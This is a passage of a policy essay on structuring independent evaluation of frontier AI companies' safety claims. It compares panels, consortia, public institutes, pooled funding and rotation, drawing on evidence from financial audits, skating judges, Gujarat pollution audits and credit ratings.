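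This bias gets worse if only the company can start a dispute, since it has no reason to contest a verdict in its favour. A fairer design would also let other evaluators and employees refer clean verdicts to the panel, and would send the panel a random sample of clean verdicts. Reviewing that sample would catch a few missed faults and, more usefully, show how often the original evaluators miss them.

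Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. A panel that spends two months negotiating access may test a different model from the one in dispute. Its members therefore need contracts and security checks before any dispute arises, and the company has to keep the disputed checkpoint, its settings and the relevant logs.

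### Joint financial audits in France and Denmark

Financial auditing has decades of experience with making two organisations jointly responsible for one opinion. France has required two auditors for listed companies since 1966. The two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign the opinion together. Denmark had a similar requirement from 1930 until 2005, so researchers could compare companies before and after it ended.

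Researchers usually judge audit quality by abnormal accruals, the accounting adjustments in a company's reported profit that its circumstances don't explain. Large ones may mean that managers made the figures look better and the auditors let them. Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found some evidence that joint audits had cost Danish companies more, but no evidence that they had improved quality on this measure. Claus Holm and Frank Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a Joint Audit System*, found that fees fell for companies that switched to a single auditor, but only if one of the two firms had previously dominated the audit.

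The French results are similar. In *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (2016), Paul André and colleagues found that French companies paid higher audit fees than British and Italian ones without having smaller abnormal accruals. But the choice of audit firms seems to matter. In *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (2009), Jere Francis, Chrystelle Richard and Ann Vanstraelen found that companies audited by at least one of the four largest international firms were less likely to have accruals that inflated profits than companies audited by two smaller firms. The difference was greater for companies audited by two of the four.

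None of this is strong evidence that a second auditor is useless. Abnormal accruals are a crude measure of whether an opinion was right. Denmark's stock market is small, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. The country also dropped joint audits in the same year the European Union introduced new accounting standards for listed companies. The comparison between countries could reflect differences in law or the risk of lawsuits. Within France, the companies that chose the largest firms may have kept better accounts anyway.

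The results are also weak evidence about full replication, because joint auditors mostly don't repeat each other's work. A joint audit is closer to splitting the work in half and having a second reviewer check each half. That makes it vulnerable to the free riding that Mukhopadhaya described in juries. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), Mingcherng Deng and colleagues showed with a theoretical model that pairing a large firm with a small one can make an audit worse, partly because each firm can leave effort to the other. For AI evaluation, the Danish and French evidence is a reason not to pay a second organisation to sign off on results without specifying which tests it must run itself.

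### Consortia

A consortium of evaluators also combines several organisations' work into one report. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia or subcontracting where no single organisation has all the expertise needed. For the weapon claim, a lead organisation might bring in a biosecurity group, a team that specialises in breaking safeguards, and a computer security firm.

This still divides the scope, but it could fix one of the main problems with separate agreements like OpenAI's if the members can share what they learn. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. The safeguards team might report that the public model reliably refuses dangerous requests, and the security firm might report that thieves are unlikely to steal the unprotected version. Neither would have considered that hundreds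 of employees can use the unprotected version from home. A lead evaluator who sees both sets of evidence is much more likely to notice this, and the company only has to negotiate access once.

But a consortium can also hide disagreement. If the lead organisation writes the only report, readers won't know if the biologists thought the conclusion too optimistic. Members may also hesitate to criticise a partner they need to invite them onto the next contract. Letting each member publish a signed statement on its own part would help with both problems. If the claim is important enough, the organiser could have two members work separately on the same part before they see each other's results.

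### The case for and against a central public body

A government could avoid most of this coordination by giving all the work to one public institute. A permanent institute can employ specialists whom a small non-profit could use only occasionally, and it can compare companies that won't share data with each other. METR, a private organisation, has done some of this. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one containing the non-public information that the companies had approved. A public institute with legal powers wouldn't need the companies' consent.

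Security clearance is another advantage. Someone judging whether a model gives real help with building a nuclear weapon may need to know classified facts about how such weapons work, which is why Anthropic began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on these tests in 2024. A single institute would also apply one standard to everyone, so a company that failed could not switch to a more lenient evaluator.

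The usual objection to a central body is that it is a single point of failure. Suppose that models from six companies all have the same dangerous fault, and that any evaluator's biology test has a 10% chance of missing it. If one central body tests all six models, there is a 10% chance that they all pass. If six independent evaluators each test one company's model, that chance falls to one in a million.

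That comparison is less favourable to distributed verification than it looks. The chance that at least one of the six models passes is 47%, and one may be enough for a disaster. But with six evaluators, at least one will almost certainly find the fault and can warn the others. If confidentiality agreements prevent that warning, the central body is safer in this example. The distributed system is much safer if evaluators can share warnings and companies must act on them.

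Political capture is harder to quantify. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, it also shifted the institute's emphasis from safety towards innovation and national security. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* later reported that the institute was to get a new director, Chris Fall. Such changes are normal in government and don't show that anyone has distorted a verdict. But if the institute were the only evaluator, a government that wanted gentler findings would only have to appoint a new director. Private evaluators risk capture by the industry instead. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the present system is open to this and depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

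Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do the audits because they would rather not rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee these organisations and could withdraw accreditation from those that did poor work, and the government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. This would combine a common standard with several separate evaluators, but it wouldn't remove political pressure. In 2025 the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, had the board's chair step down.

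American states have begun to try similar combinations. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut can select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state standards in a pilot. California will also designate IVOs, but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut could check how consistent its IVOs are by having two of them assess the same system, at least in a sample of cases.

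## Testing whether a panel is harder to pressure than one evaluator

A panel of three evaluators is only sometimes harder to pressure than a single evaluator. A common reason for appointing a panel is that a company that wants to bury a finding would have to bribe or frighten more people. But under majority rule, the company can block a finding without winning over every member, and sometimes a single threat is enough to silence them all.

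### What pressure does to the odds

Suppose a model has a real fault, and each evaluator independently finds it with probability 0.7. Pressure then silences each evaluator with probability 0.3, and a silenced evaluator looks the same as one who found nothing. A lone evaluator reports the fault with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49. Suppose also that, without pressure, each evaluator would wrongly flag a sound model with probability 0.1, and that pressure silences false alarms as often as true ones. The table compares a lone evaluator with four ways of using three evaluators.

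| Arrangement | Reports a real fault | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Three under separate pressure, majority decides | 0.485 | 0.014 |
| Three under separate pressure, each may publish alone | 0.867 | 0.196 |
| Three, any flag counts, but one threat silences all of them | 0.681 | 0.190 |
| Three vote by majority inside one organisation, which one threat can silence | 0.549 | 0.020 |

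Under majority rule, the chance of a report is 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³ = 0.485, slightly below the 0.49 for a single evaluator. Without pressure, the two extra evaluators would have raised the chance from 0.70 to 0.784. Pressure lowers each evaluator's chance of reporting below one half, and in that range a majority is less likely to report than a single evaluator.

If each evaluator may publish alone, the fault stays hidden only when each of the three either misses it or falls silent, which has probability 0.51³, or about 0.133. That advantage shrinks if one threat can silence everybody, because the panel then reports nothing 30% of the time, however many members it has. Three colleagues who vote inside one organisation are no harder to silence than a lone evaluator, and they do slightly better only because they correct each other's mistakes.

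The next table varies the strength of the pressure.

| Chance of silencing | One evaluator | Majority of three | Any of three may publish | Any flag counts, one threat silences all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.876 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.282 | 0.725 | 0.487 |

A majority vote of three evaluators does better than a single evaluator only if pressure silences each member less than about 29% of the time. Majority rule is therefore reasonable under mild pressure but a bad choice under strong pressure, when people most want a panel.

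In practice, threats are usually partly shared. A company might be able to cancel every evaluator's access with one decision and also pressure individual evaluators. If shared and separate threats are equally likely, and together still silence each evaluator 30% of the time, three evaluators who are each allowed to publish will report the fault with probability 0.78.

Letting each of three evaluators publish exposes more faults than relying on one evaluator, but it also raises more false alarms. In a batch of 1,000 models, 100 of them faulty, it exposes 87 faults instead of 49 and wrongly accuses 176 sound models instead of 63. That is about three extra false alarms for each extra fault. Under pressure, this rule is better than majority rule if a missed fault is at least a little over four times as bad as a false alarm. Without pressure, that threshold was about 12 times. An organiser who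 expects pressure should therefore accept a rule that flags models more readily than accuracy alone would justify.

Assuming that pressure silences true and false findings equally probably understates the harm it does. A company can often rebut a false finding with evidence, so it has more reason to suppress a true one.

Majority rule does badly here partly because it counts a missing report as a clean verdict. If the organiser noticed each missing report and replaced the evaluator with someone the company couldn't pressure, the majority would again catch 78.4% of faults. Requiring every evaluator to publish something on a fixed date would make missing reports easy to notice, but it wouldn't do the same for softened reports.

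### Buying a committee

So far we have assumed that each evaluator gives way three times in ten, whatever the others do. In theory, a company that plans its pressure can do better. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if they can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

A 2004 working version of *Bribing Voters* explains the trick with an example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, but all three oppose this. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green if their vote is decisive. Each neighbour is therefore better off voting yes, whatever the other two do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer owes only three pennies.

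A company could make the same offer to three evaluators who have all found a fault. Suppose the majority decides, and each evaluator would regard the wrongful clearance of the model as a loss of 100. The company offers 1 for a vote to clear it, and a further 100 if that vote is decisive. Each evaluator faces these outcomes:

| What the other two do | Outcome of reporting the fault | Outcome of clearing the model |
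|---|---|---|
| Both report the fault | 0 | 1 |
| One reports it, one clears the model | 0 | 1 (a loss of 100 and a payment of 101) |
| Both clear the model | −100 | −99 |

In every row, an evaluator does better by 1 by clearing the model. All three therefore clear it, each ends up 99 worse off, and the company pays 3 in total. A lone evaluator with the same preferences would have required at least 100 to clear the model. Talking beforehand doesn't help the panel, because each evaluator still gains by breaking a promise to report, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

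The trick works for committees of any size, under any rule that lets the briber win without every member's vote. If all three evaluators must agree before the panel clears a model, each vote to clear is decisive once the other two have agreed, so the company has to pay each evaluator in full, about 300 in all. This is the same as the any-flag rule, which therefore resists a calculating briber as well as random pressure. If the panel must instead be unanimous to find fault, the company needs only one vote to block the finding and can get it for almost nothing.

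These are extreme results, and Dal Bó relaxes the assumptions behind them. A briber who can't tell whose vote was decisive has to fully compensate two of the three members, which costs 200 in the example. The price also rises if members care how they vote as well as what the committee decides. An evaluator who would need 50 to overcome scruples about signing a false report must be paid at least that much even when the signature changes nothing, so three signatures cost 150. Most evaluators presumably have some such scruples. The model also assumes that members trust the briber to pay.

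Another defence is to let the committee change its own rule after hearing the offers. If any one member can insist on unanimity, the company has to compensate everyone. Dal Bó warns that in most real committees this would in effect give each member a veto over everything. This matters less for a panel whose flags only trigger a closer examination.

*Bribing Voters* is about promises, but a bluff can have the same effect. The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa appears to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury, according to trial testimony discussed in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*. A juror who believes this will settle for a smaller bribe, because one honest vote won't change the result. A company could get some of the same effect without any money by telling each evaluator that the other two seem comfortable with the model. Evaluators can check this claim if they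 can contact each other without going through the company.

### Adding threats to bribes

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) added punishment to the theory of bribery. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the choice that drug cartels gave Colombian judges between a bribe and a bullet. Suppose an official who faces no threat would want at least c to do a corrupt favour. If refusing brings a punishment as bad as losing p, the official will accept any bribe of at least c − p. For example, if an evaluator would want 100 to suppress a finding, and the company can credibly threaten a lawsuit that would cost the evaluator 60, a bribe of 40 is enough.

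The evaluator ends up 60 worse off whether they refuse and face the lawsuit or accept 40 for something that costs them 100. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to choose another career, so in the model, threats lower the quality of officials as well as corrupting their decisions. Threats also make bribes smaller, so the absence of suspicious payments is poor evidence that an evaluator was free from pressure.

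Another advantage of threats is that the company has to carry them out only against people who refuse. This matters for the intuition that a larger group is harder to pressure. Dal Bó and colleagues' model covers one official at a time, but they also describe a campaign against hundreds, in which the effort evidently didn't grow in proportion to the number of people threatened. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 of the 1,098 mayors in one region resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

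Dal Bó and colleagues count legal harassment and smear campaigns as punishment, along with physical violence. AI companies won't use violence against their evaluators, but legal harassment and smears can frighten bystanders in the same way. If a company sues one evaluator on a panel of three, the other two may go quiet without being threatened themselves, which brings a panel of separate organisations closer to the case where one threat silences everyone.

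Having several evaluators helps more if they publish at the same time. Suppose that a lawsuit would cost any of three evaluators 90, that each would accept a cost of up to 50 to publish, and that the company can afford to sue only one of them. An evaluator who published alone would be the obvious target, so none is willing to do it. If all three publish on the same day, each has a one-in-three chance of being sued, for an expected cost of 30, and all three are willing. But each has to trust the others to go ahead, and the plan fails if the company can afford three lawsuits.

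Making people harder to bribe can invite threats. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and that criminal groups turned to violence against them instead. An organiser who makes an evaluator financially independent of a company may therefore have to think harder about how else the company could apply pressure.

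### The effect of one ally

People also give way because everyone else in the room disagrees with them, even when nobody has offered or threatened anything. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the psychologist Solomon Asch asked 123 college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members of each student's group were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with it 37% of the time, although people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave in.

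*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that one opponent had almost no effect on students' answers, while two opponents produced wrong answers 14% of the time and three produced 32%. Adding more made little further difference. Breaking the group's unanimity mattered much more. When one other person gave the right answer, students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. If that ally later switched to the majority, students gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally.

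Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's basic experiment in *The Power of Social Influence* (2023), placing each of 210 participants in a group with five confederates. The error rate was 33%, close to Asch's. Paying participants for correct answers reduced it to 25%. When the confederates gave opinions on political statements instead of judging lines, participants conformed 38% of the time. The experiment didn't include an ally, so it doesn't directly test the finding that matters most for panels, which is that having an ally reduces conformity.

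If allies help evaluators in this way, the calculation at the start understates the benefit of a panel. Suppose that knowing a colleague has found the same fault reduces an evaluator's probability of staying silent from 0.3 to 0.075. A majority of three would then report the fault with probability 0.71 instead of 0.485. These figures are only illustrative. Asch's students faced embarrassment in front of strangers, and an evaluator worried about losing a contract may be less reassured by having an ally.

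Asch's experiments are another reason for panel members to write down their findings before they confer. On a panel of three, an evaluator who has seen something odd and hears two confident colleagues say the model is fine is in the same position as Asch's students with two opponents, but with evidence much less clear than the length of a line. If all three write down their findings first, that evaluator may still find an ally.

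### Figure skating judges with and without names

Competitive skating has tried both open and secret scoring, so it is one of the few settings where we can see how secrecy affects a panel under pressure. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, nine judges gave the pairs gold medal to a Russian couple by five votes to four. The French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to favour the Russians, but later took this back. Whether or not she was pressured, someone who can change one judge's vote can change the result when a panel is split that closely.

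The International Skating Union (ISU) responded by hiding which judge gave each mark. The reasoning was sound but incomplete. A federation that can't see how a judge voted can't reward the judge for keeping a bargain or punish them for breaking it.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested the result in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014). Since he could no longer compare one judge's marks with another's, he looked at whether skaters scored better when a judge from their own country sat on the panel. This advantage combines the judge's own favouritism with any votes gained by trading with colleagues. If secrecy had broken up the trading, the advantage should have shrunk, but it grew slightly. Zitzewitz couldn't isolate the effect of anonymity because the ISU had changed the scoring system and the way it chose which marks counted at around the same time, but the reform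 as a whole didn't achieve its purpose.

The ISU voted in 2016 to make judges' names public again. Its outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, opposed this because he feared that the collusion of 2002 would return, according to KSL's *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union*. Later evidence doesn't support his fear. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) reports that the extra marks judges give to compatriots fell by 44% to 51% over ten seasons. The fall was uneven, with two sharp drops, in 2018/19 and 2021/22, that coincided with the ISU's sanctions on judges for national bias and its decision to step up statistical screening of their scores. Publishing the names lets outsiders do the same screening, but the timing suggests that judges changed their behaviour when somebody acted on the results.

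The study also found that judges favoured their compatriots more when the skaters' close rivals also had compatriots on the panel. Organisers who appoint people with opposite loyalties to balance a panel may find that the loyalties don't cancel out if each member expects the others to be biased and compensates in advance.

Publishing judges' names with their scores hasn't ended disputes over judging. AP reported that at the 2026 Winter Olympics, the French ice dance judge scored the French couple nearly eight points above the Americans in the free dance. The Americans would have won gold without that judge's scores. The ISU replied that some range of scores is normal and that it had full confidence in the scores given. A large gap doesn't prove bias, because judges can honestly disagree. But under the old anonymous system, nobody outside the ISU could have traced the gap to a particular judge.

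### Discarding the extreme scores

Another way to protect a panel is to limit how much one compromised member can change the result. Many sports drop each performance's highest and lowest scores and average the rest. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied what happened when freeski halfpipe adopted this rule in the 2018/19 season. The event had always published its judges' names. The study covers 29,383 scores, each out of 100.

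Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. Judges with a compatriot competing also gave the highest score on their five-member panel 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from unbiased judges. After the change, the difference in points was 0.125, too small to distinguish from chance. Krumer and colleagues conclude that the rule removed some of the biased scores and also made judges more honest.

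The evidence for this is weaker than the two averages suggest, because the fall from 0.365 to 0.125 is not statistically significant. In men's finals the bias fell significantly, from 0.635 to 0.105, but in women's finals it barely changed, from 0.477 to 0.468. The panels also grew from five judges to six or seven, but Krumer and colleagues calculate that the move to six could mechanically explain a fall of at most 20%, compared with the overall fall of 66%.

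Trimming works well when most of the panel is honest and the main risk is an inflated score from a friend. It works poorly for finding faults under pressure, because the extreme score may come from the only evaluator who resisted. Suppose five evaluators rate a model's danger out of ten, and four give 2, 2, 3 and 3 while the fifth gives 9. The plain average is 3.8, but dropping the highest and lowest scores reduces it to 2.7. An organiser who wants to average scores should still investigate outliers before discarding them.

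### What secret votes protect and what they hide

A secret vote protects evaluators from anyone who wants proof of how they voted before paying a bribe or carrying out a threat. It also prevents a briber from paying only for decisive votes. But it hides who voted to clear a dangerous model, so an evaluator who gave in to pressure faces no personal consequences for it. Dal Bó works out which effect is larger.

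Suppose again that each of three evaluators loses 100 from a wrongful clearance, and a further r if they lose their position over it. If votes are secret, the public can only blame the whole panel, so the company has to compensate two members for both losses, which costs 2(100 + r). If votes are open, only those who voted to clear the model take the blame, and the company pays the lower of 2(100 + r) and 3r. With r at 50, buying the panel costs 300 under secret voting and 150 under open voting. With r at 250, it costs 700 under both. Secrecy therefore makes the panel more expensive to buy only while r is below 200, twice the loss from the decision itself. Above that, open voting is just as safe, and the public can remove the members who gave way and keep the others.

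An evaluator's reputation suffers only if someone later discovers that a clean verdict was wrong. This may take years for a claim about biological weapons, or never happen. The blame also has to come from people who want accurate verdicts. Zitzewitz (2006) found that biased judges were less likely to get Olympic appointments in ski jumping, where a central body seemed to choose them, but more likely to get them in figure skating, where national federations did. If companies choose their own evaluators, a public record of severe verdicts could cost an evaluator work.

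Votes are also hard to keep secret on a small panel. A unanimous verdict reveals all three votes. After a split verdict, the company can often guess the dissenter from the questions each evaluator asked and the documents they requested, and an evaluator who wants a reward can show the company a draft as evidence of their vote. Technical findings are even harder to keep anonymous, because the evidence usually shows who ran the test. The right to publish alone gave the most protection from pressure in the calculation, but an evaluator who uses it gives up secrecy.

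A compromise is to seal all findings until a common publication date, then release them together with the evaluators' names. Until then, the company doesn't know whom to press, and no evaluator has to publish first. The company can still promise evaluators a payment to be made after publication, when it can read every verdict. The any-flag rule is a better defence against that, since the company would have to pay every member in full. Individual staff may still need anonymity if they fear harassment. Their organisation can then sign the report while an outside overseer holds their names.

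Permanent secrecy about who gave which verdict would also prevent anyone from calculating how often two evaluators make the same mistakes, or from noticing that one of them has cleared every model a particular company has submitted.

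## Appointing and paying evaluators

A company has little need to bribe or threaten an evaluator if it can choose a lenient one at the start or replace a strict one afterwards. Even without a threat, an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to soften a finding.

Suppose a company renews a lenient evaluator's yearly contract nine times in ten, but a strict evaluator's only half the time. On average, the lenient evaluator will work for the company for ten years and the strict one for two, so the strict evaluator loses eight years of fees. If the rules cap every appointment at three years, the averages fall to 2.7 and 1.75 years, and the strict evaluator loses about one year of fees. With a fixed term that the company can neither shorten nor extend, a strict evaluator loses no fees from this company, although other companies may still avoid an evaluator known to be strict.

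An organiser has to decide who chooses the evaluator, who pays, how long the appointment lasts, and which ties disqualify a candidate. The strongest evidence on the first two questions comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because auditors needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

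In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A randomly chosen 240 stayed in the old system, and the other 233 had new terms:

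1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

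Back-checks at plants in the old system showed that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo and colleagues (2013), shows that auditors' readings for airborne particles put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there.

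The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new terms applied, so better auditors can't explain the reduction. A firm's behaviour can depend heavily on who appoints and pays it, which makes an AI company's assurance that its evaluator is honest and well qualified less informative than it sounds.

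The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

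More frequent inspections alone achieved less. The project also raised government inspections at some plants from two to four a year. These plants received more citations, but in the preliminary results their pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues thought the inspections were still too many steps away from a penalty. An AI evaluator's accurate report may have just as little effect if nobody has to act on it.

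### Why nobody can say which part worked

Each of the 233 plants got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone:

- With random assignment alone, a plant could still pay its auditor on the side, and an auditor on a low fee would still skip measurements.
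- With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.
- With a higher fee alone, an auditor could pocket the extra money and change nothing.

The bonus probably made auditors' reports more accurate. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else may have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also have an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, where back-checks were new and no bonus was at stake. Their reports under the new terms didn't improve in the same way, perhaps because they had expected back-checks there for nearly two years.

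The old system's three-year limit on auditing the same plant had not prevented widespread false reporting. Such a limit makes an auditor less dependent on one client, but a lenient auditor can easily find another.

Gujarat later made random assignment permanent. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who audits a plant. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. This suggests a cheaper option for organisers who can't set up a central fund, which is to let the company provide the money but not choose the evaluator or negotiate the fee.

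### Adapting the package to AI evaluation

Copying the Gujarat package directly would cause three problems, the first of which is the bonus. Competent evaluators can get very different results from the same model if one is better at prompting it, whereas competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney. Paying evaluators to match each other would therefore penalise whoever found more. Paying for accuracy makes more sense where the organiser knows the right answer, as when someone has deliberately planted a fault in the model.

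The second problem is that AI evaluators write few reports. A Gujarat audit team could handle 15 plants with three visits each, so a team that invented all its readings was almost certain to fail a 20% back-check. An AI evaluator who writes four reports a year and falsifies one has only a 20% chance of having that report checked. To deter this, the penalty would have to be more than five times what the evaluator gains, or far more than a fifth of the reports would have to be checked, at least for the most serious claims.

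Random assignment also needs enough candidates. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the sampled plants in the first year, but perhaps only two or three organisations can judge whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. A random draw between two evaluators still takes the choice away from the company, but it does less to prevent favours, because the company knows it will probably deal with both again.

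### Competition among credit-rating agencies

Credit ratings are a reason not to count on standards rising as more evaluators enter the field. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays the agency. Investors want accurate ratings, but borrowers want high ones, which let them borrow more cheaply.

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the American credit rating market until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare the two older agencies' ratings under weaker and stronger competition.

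Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies' ratings were higher, less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. Where competition was weak, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where competition was strong.

Becker and Milbourn suggest two explanations. Competition reduces the profits an agency expects in future years, so the agency has less to lose if its reputation suffers. Competition also gives borrowers more chance to shop for a favourable rating.

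This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random. Fitch might have grown fastest where ratings were already getting worse for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone, and got similar results. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that the relationship depends on how the analysis allows for differences between industries.

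Other studies support the general concern. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) describes research on companies in many countries which found that global rating agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

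The risk in AI evaluation comes from evaluators competing for the approval of the companies they judge. A large pool of qualified evaluators is still useful because it makes random assignment practical and lets an organiser appoint a panel. An outside body can choose among competing evaluators based on the quality of their plans and their past accuracy, without involving the company.

### Pooled funds

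Kalkar and colleagues propose such a body for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, scaled to how much evaluation their systems need. One body would decide which IVOs are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay them. Interested IVOs would submit plans for the work. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans, then choose among the rest by rotation or open competition.

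A company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The IVO would receive its fee in stages, for example when it finishes data collection and when it delivers the report. Its pay wouldn't depend on the verdict. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying more for finding more faults, which would reward false alarms.

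Pooling weakens each company's hold over its evaluator. An evaluator who relies on one client can lose all their income over one unwelcome report. If six companies contribute equally to a voluntary fund and one leaves, the fund loses a sixth of its income. If fees are compulsory, a company can't threaten even that loss. But the companies may all want lighter scrutiny, and pooling gives no protection when they do. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both companies and IVOs from governing the fund.

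Several existing bodies work partly in this way. Public companies pay for the board that oversees American financial auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a trust to fund the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove content. The trust began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but it could decline to add more, which would eventually close the board.

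A fund also takes time to award contracts, and Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. The administrator would therefore need a list of evaluators who have already passed security checks and can start at once.

Without a law, nobody can force companies to contribute, but an organiser can reduce their influence. The company could pay the whole fee in advance to a third party, which would then draw the evaluator from a list of qualified candidates. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit-rating agencies that required payment upfront, so that an agency's fee no longer depended on the borrower liking the rating. The draw is more important than the advance payment, because paying in advance doesn't stop a company from hiring someone else next time.

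### Rotation and cooling-off periods

The longer evaluators work inside a company, the better they understand its systems, but they also become closer to its staff. Rotation limits how long the same person or organisation can evaluate a company. A cooling-off period requires people to wait before moving between a company and a role evaluating it.

Nuclear and bank regulators rotate their inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs the resident inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants and has long limited an inspector's time at one plant to seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, changes the examiner in charge of a large bank about every five years. Federal law also makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the government before taking a paid job with a bank they recently oversaw.

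Rotation wastes some expertise each time. If a nuclear inspector needs a year to learn how a plant works, learning would take up 14% of each posting under a seven-year limit and half under a two-year limit. An AI evaluator who needs three months to learn a company's systems would lose a quarter of a one-year posting, but only 8% of a three-year one. Rotation wastes somewhat less expertise at an AI company than at a nuclear plant, because AI companies change their systems so quickly that part of what a departing evaluator knows would soon be out of date anyway.

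An evaluation team can replace its members gradually instead of all at once. If a team of six replaces two members each year, everyone stays for three years, and four of the six always have at least a year's experience. This fits the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend, and it limits friendships with the company's staff. It does not reduce the evaluating organisation's incentive to keep the contract, so the organisation also needs a fixed term or an outside body that decides on renewal.

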